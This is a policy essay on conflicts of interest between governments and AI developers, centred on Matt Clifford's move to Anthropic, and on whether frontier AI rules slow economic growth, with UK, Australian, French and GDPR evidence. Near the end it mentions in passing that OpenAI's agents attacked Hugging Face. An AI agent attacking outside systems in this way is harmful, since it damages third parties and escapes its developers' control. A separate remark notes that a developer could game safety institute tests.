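In July 2022, Matt Clifford became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money (Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*). He also advised Sunak and later Keir Starmer on AI. In January 2025, while he still chaired ARIA, the government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan and directly appointed him as the prime minister's AI adviser, an unpaid role (Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025)). He stepped down as adviser later that year.

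On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired Clifford as managing director for international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* describes the job as leading the company's work with governments outside North America, including Britain's. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Clifford would represent the company to a government whose AI policy he had helped to write, just as the company and the government were about to disagree over access to models.

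Matt Clifford at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. The agency has commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said he had no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them.

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, she asked how the government had assessed the conflict, what would prevent Clifford from sharing valuable information from ARIA, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him sit out certain decisions. Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria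 chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six more questions, which are set out in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told the minister about the job, what the arrangement with Anthropic was, which criteria officials had used and whether they had considered how it would look. He also asked the government to publish its assessment and to review the rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

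The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. The minister let him remain as chair, under stricter conditions, until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

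McDonald also asked officials to consider how the department could better handle conflicts of interest. This is narrower than the review of job moves that Byrne had requested. McDonald did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for such safeguards, although Onwurah had asked. The department had allowed Clifford to hold both jobs, and he gave one up only after the arrangement became public and an MP objected.

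None of this is evidence that Clifford wrote the 2025 plan to please Anthropic. He wrote it more than a year and a half before he took the job, and its support for data centres and wider use of AI suited many companies as well as the government's wish for growth. The more realistic concern is that Anthropic could now benefit from his knowledge of which officials make decisions and what they worry about. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told reporters that a company gains a huge advantage when it hires someone who recently had inside knowledge of AI policy, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Politicians have made similar moves, including Sunak, who became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne, who joined OpenAI.

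### Why institutes still need people from the industry

Barring everyone with industry ties from government would make safety institutes much worse at their work. Few people outside the leading developers have built frontier models, and the developers pay far more than governments. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel argues that regulators need people who have worked close to the technology, but that the public loses control if private companies alone judge what regulators should know. Lending company staff to regulators builds expertise, but it also raises concerns about people moving between government and industry.

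The UK government tried to manage conflicts of interest when Ian Hogarth, an AI investor, became chair of the taskforce that later became UK AISI. Sarah Munby, the technology department's top official, wrote in a letter published by UK Parliament that she had reviewed his investments with him in detail and was arranging safeguards for each. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic, which removes a conflict more completely than sitting out a meeting.

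The risks also depend on the job and the direction of the move. An engineer who joins an institute from OpenAI can test other companies' models at first, and colleagues can check the results. An engineer who leaves for a developer knows how the institute tests models, which could help the company do well on a test without making its model safer. A policy adviser who leaves takes contacts and knowledge of policy, and nobody can easily check how the company uses them. It therefore makes sense to have stricter rules for senior policy advisers who leave than for technical staff who join, although long waiting periods would also deter some good people from government work.

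### What the public wants

Britain would probably have a frontier AI law by now if its government followed public opinion. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' survey had a similar result.

The American figures in the same paper are less relevant. Of 2,000 responses about the use of AI, 68% mentioned risks to privacy and civil rights. A Pew survey found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable with AI in their own health care. People may be uncomfortable with a technology without wanting a law on it, and neither question was about slowing the development of frontier models.

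Poll questions like these also do not mention any trade-offs. Support might fall if a question said that a rule could delay new models or reduce investment in the country, or it might hold up, since many people do not use the newest models. The gap between the polls and the policy could exist because companies have captured ministers or because ministers have more urgent problems.

### When governments refused what developers wanted

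Governments do not always do what AI developers ask. Trump turned down the binding rules that OpenAI requested in September 2026, Newsom refused most of the exemptions the company wanted from SB 53, and the European Commission would not pause its rules for general-purpose models.

Anthropic's experience in Washington strongly suggests that the company does not control American AI policy. The Commerce Department restricted its best models in June 2026. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was also dealing with a Pentagon blacklist.

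However, some of these refusals pleased other companies. When Trump rejected new federal rules, he disappointed Anthropic and OpenAI but did what investors such as Andreessen Horowitz had long wanted. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave OpenAI, Google and Meta the result they had asked for, although Anthropic had cautiously supported the final bill. Public requests may also be a poor guide to what a company wants. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

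It is also easier to stop a law than to pass one. A developer that wants to block a bill may need to convince only one governor or committee chair, while one that wants a new law needs a majority in the legislature and usually a signature. With the same influence, companies will therefore weaken or delay more rules than they create. This makes Trump's refusal of OpenAI's request weaker evidence against industry influence than the Commission's refusal to pause the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could have proposed that pause along with the delay to the high-risk rules, but it chose not to.

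## Whether AI rules slow growth

Governments may hold back AI rules because companies want them to, but governments may also be right that the rules would cost too much. Ministers in Britain and Australia cite large estimates of what AI will add to their economies. Those estimates measure the benefit of using AI, but not how much a safety law for a few large developers would reduce it.

### Britain's £47 billion

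In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan and claimed that AI could be worth an average of up to £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade. The government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) credits the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with the underlying estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it.

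The press release does not show the calculation. But £47 billion is 1.5% of about £3.1 trillion, roughly the size of the British economy, so it is probably the value of each year's extra growth. Ten years of that extra growth would make output about 16% higher than without AI. The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an entry in its database of AI policies, says more cautiously that the effect depends on how widely people adopt AI and could be gradual.

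The £47 billion is an upper limit for full adoption. It is not a comparison of Britain with and without an AI law. The government could have required testing of frontier models and still got the full gain, provided developers kept releasing their models in Britain.

IMF economists have since published a lower estimate. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) expect AI to raise British output by about 8% over ten years, half of what 1.5 percentage points a year would give. Only 1.4% comes from higher total factor productivity (more output from the same labour and capital), and most of the rest comes from extra investment. Their model assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper and that Britain has already dealt with its planning delays, high energy costs and shortage of finance for growing companies.

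By June 2026 ministers were citing the OECD instead. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) puts the possible gain at £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. This gain would also come from AI adoption, and the range is so wide that the effect of a frontier AI law could easily be smaller than the gap between the two figures.

### Australia's A$116 billion

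Australia's Productivity Commission did show its working. It multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will help with by the average gain in those tasks, as the economist Daron Acemoglu had done for the United States. The Commission's final report explains where it departed from him:

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
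| Share of those where using AI would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy over a decade | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Most of the difference comes from the second row. The Commission thought computing would get cheaper and many firms would buy ready-made AI tools instead of building their own. It assumed AI would often save equipment and office space as well as labour.

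The Commission then divided 2.3% by labour's share of national income, 53%, to get a rise of about 4.3% in output per worker. In an economy of A$2.67 trillion, this would add about A$116 billion to yearly output once the gains had arrived. People often mistake this figure for a total over the decade.

The A$116 billion estimate is very uncertain. With a productivity gain of 0.5%, the lowest in the studies the Productivity Commission reviewed, the result would be A$26 billion. The Commission itself had said in an earlier submission that a robust forecast was difficult. The Human Technology Institute, at the University of Technology Sydney, complained that the interim report forcefully presented gains that were speculative or rested on unproven assumptions. In August 2026 the consultancy EY also arrived at A$116 billion, according to Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to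 Australian economy* (2026). EY's modelling was separate, and with forecasts this uncertain the match may be a coincidence.

The Commission acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the effect of AI policy reforms. Yet its press release on the interim report put the A$116 billion under the heading "Regulating AI for growth", and the headline of Brookes's article, *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn*, tied the whole sum to a pause in regulation. A reader could easily conclude that the mandatory guardrails would have cost Australia A$116 billion.

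The guardrails' real cost depends on how much they would have reduced adoption. If they lowered the share of tasks where AI is profitable from 70% to 60%, the gain for the whole economy would fall to about 2.0%, worth A$99 billion, so the guardrails would cost about A$17 billion a year. The ten-point fall is only an illustration, and the Commission does not offer a figure. The guardrails would also have covered lenders, employers and many other businesses. The narrower duties that Australia promised in November 2026 fall on frontier developers, so they would reduce adoption only if developers released fewer models in Australia or charged more for them.

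### The cost of unclear rules

In the IMF paper, Bellon and colleagues assume that regulatory uncertainty holds back 20% of potential AI adoption in Britain, and model what happens if the government removes half of that uncertainty. They leave the other half because it reflects worthwhile safeguards, such as keeping a qualified person responsible for medical decisions. After ten years, output is 1.72 percentage points higher than in their main forecast. At the rate the paper uses to convert output into pounds, this is worth about £52 billion a year.

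The 20% figure is weak support for this result. It matches the share of executives in a PwC survey who reported significant regulatory limitations, but a fifth of executives reporting such limitations does not mean the country loses a fifth of its AI adoption.

This uncertainty mostly affects companies that use AI. A hospital may not know who is liable for an AI tool's mistake, and a bank may not know what its regulator will accept. The paper calls for the government to answer such questions, which in some cases would mean writing more rules, so it is a better argument for clear rules than for fewer rules.

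Businesses also face bigger obstacles to adopting AI than regulation. In British government research, 71% of firms said that a lack of identified uses held back adoption, and 60% cited a lack of skills. Bellon and colleagues point out that regulation always features prominently in such surveys but never comes first for British businesses overall.

### Evidence from French labour law

To find out whether regulation causes firms to innovate less, economists need to compare similar firms that face different rules. French labour law makes this possible, because a company's obligations increase sharply when it reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. Successful innovation makes a company grow, so a company with 49 employees takes on extra obligations if it innovates successfully, and these work like a tax on the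 rewards of innovation.

The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues also found that a rise in demand for a firm's products, for reasons outside its control, normally encourages innovation, but much less so among firms just below the threshold. The result is fairly convincing because French firms of nearly the same size share the same national culture and capital markets.

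The economists fitted a model to these data and estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, a loss equivalent to 2.2% of consumption. These totals depend on the model more than the pattern around the threshold does. The rules reduced incremental innovation but not radical breakthroughs. The economists conclude in VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* that estimates of regulatory costs are too low if they ignore innovation.

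The main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws also start at a threshold, $500 million in yearly revenue. But few developers are near it, and one that kept its revenue below it would give up a lot of growth to avoid a modest cost. Developers might be more tempted to stay below the computing threshold, because they could do so by training a slightly smaller model. That is conjecture, and it can't be settled with the French study.

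### Evidence from EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is a closer comparison because it regulates digital technology. The Commission's final report summarises several studies of its effects. Jia and colleagues found that venture investment in technology fell by 24% in the EU relative to the United States. Janssen and colleagues found that the number of new apps on the Google Play store fell by half. Other researchers found that European firms stored less data and that data-intensive firms made lower profits.

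These effects are large, and they are good evidence that digital regulation does some economic harm. The Commission lists some limits to this evidence. Most of it covers only the first years of the GDPR, and firms may have adapted since. Many American companies also had to comply with the law, so comparisons with the United States may understate its effect. Some of the missing apps may have relied on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop, in which case their absence is partly a benefit.

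The GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, including two people making an app. Its results are therefore a reasonable warning about the EU's high-risk rules or Australia's original guardrails, which also cover many ordinary businesses. They are much weaker evidence about laws that cover only a handful of developers. Those laws may still hurt start-ups indirectly if they delay the frontier models that start-ups build products on.

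The two bodies of research also differ on which kind of innovation declines. The French rules reduced only incremental innovation, whereas a GDPR study cited by the Commission found a shift away from radical innovation. The effect seems to depend on what a rule requires, which is another reason not to apply either result directly to AI.

There is little evidence yet about the effects of the AI laws themselves, because they are so new. California's has applied since January 2026, the European Commission could not fine frontier developers until August, and South Korea has suspended its fines. In mid-2025, a year after the EU's AI Act came into force, about 37% of businesses in the EU used AI, compared with 36% in the United States and 34% in Britain, according to Bellon and colleagues. The EU was therefore not behind in using AI, though most of the act's duties had not yet started and the surveys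 did not all ask the same questions.

In research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11% of model releases were delayed or withheld in the EU, compared with 7% in Britain. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so the four-point gap is a better guide to the effect of EU rules than the full 11%, though it may partly reflect EU laws on competition and other subjects.

### What compliance might cost a developer

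Privacy spending gives a rough idea of what frontier duties might cost, because privacy laws and frontier AI laws both require risk assessments, documents, incident reports and specialist staff. In a survey that the Productivity Commission used, companies with revenue of at least $20 billion spent less than 0.02% of it on privacy each year, while those with less than $100 million spent at least 0.5%. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is probably more expensive, because it takes computing power and scarce experts, so the table includes a case where the duties cost ten times as much as privacy.

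| | Developer at the $500 million threshold | Developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy spending as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Yearly cost at that rate | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Yearly cost if frontier duties are ten times as expensive | $25 million | $40 million |
| Higher cost as a share of revenue | 5% | 0.2% |

The larger developer would earn the $40 million back in less than a day. For the smaller one, 5% of revenue could mean hiring fewer researchers, although the table probably exaggerates its costs by using the rate for much smaller companies. The complaint that fixed costs favour incumbents is therefore partly justified. The exemptions in California and New York protect start-ups, but a company that has just crossed the threshold has to compete with rivals forty times its size.

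Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a rule held back a new model for 30 days and the developer with $20 billion in revenue lost a tenth of its sales during that time, the developer would lose about $164 million, or 41 times the $4 million in the table. The laws in California, New York and the EU avoid most of this cost because they do not make developers wait for approval. A law requiring an independent audit before each release, as Senator Maria Cantwell wants, could cause such delays unless the auditors worked quickly.

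### Whether rules can help growth

Supporters of regulation argue that people will use AI more if they trust it. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote in June 2026 that AI would spread only if people were confident that it was safe. This is plausible for products that people deal with directly, but more conjectural for laws on frontier AI. A clinic choosing note-taking software cares about mistakes and patients' privacy, and probably does not know whether the model's developer has published a plan for preventing catastrophes.

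The argument that legal certainty helps growth has more support, though mostly from companies with an interest in the outcome. An Australian technology industry group told the Productivity Commission that unfinished legislation had created a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. The software company MYOB wanted to know what had happened to the proposed guardrails. The health company Montu feared excessive regulation but also saw risks in a lack of clear rules. A government could have met much of this demand for certainty by either passing the guardrails or dropping them quickly. Britain has promised a frontier AI law since 2024 without publishing one, which has left developers uncertain and the public without the protection of such a law.

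Rules may also prevent expensive accidents, and neither the Commission nor the IMF economists subtract losses from accidents from their forecasts. A law that cost ten large developers $4 million a year each would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $4 billion accident by one percentage point. Nobody can yet measure that reduction well, but treating it as zero is also an assumption. Accidents also cause delays, as when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

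### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the common view that Europe has few large technology companies because it regulates too much. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames a fragmented European market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and less success in attracting talented foreigners. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness blamed some of the same problems, but also regulation.

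The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant well before the GDPR applied. Britain's experience supports her too, because its start-ups also struggle to grow even though it has no equivalent of the AI Act. They raise almost three-quarters of their earliest funding at home but less than a third once they need to expand, according to the IMF paper. Restructuring costs a British firm about 19 months' salary per employee, compared with about seven for an American firm. Britain also has the highest electricity prices in the G7.

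Bradford's argument shows that Europe would probably have lagged even without its digital rules, though the GDPR studies suggest that the rules made matters somewhat worse. A government that dropped an AI law to promote growth would still face the larger obstacles.

### Whether developers would leave

Opponents of regulation also warn that companies will invest elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, paused its Stargate UK data centre project, citing both the regulatory environment and energy costs. Britain had no frontier AI law for it to avoid. Data centres depend heavily on planning permission and electricity, and some British sites have faced waits of up to five years for a grid connection.

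A developer that moved abroad would still be subject to most frontier laws unless it stopped offering its models in the markets they cover. Its withdrawal could be very expensive for a country that imports its frontier models. In one scenario, Bellon and colleagues assume that foreign AI becomes 25% more expensive to adopt. After five years, AI then raises British output by 0.54% instead of 3.26%, a loss of about £82 billion a year.

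This is a good reason for a medium-sized country to avoid rules that would drive developers away. But a modest testing or reporting law is unlikely to do that when compliance costs a large developer well under 1% of its revenue. The scenario is about trade restrictions and suppliers with too much market power, not safety law. Britain had trouble getting new American models in 2026 because the White House had asked developers to hold them back.
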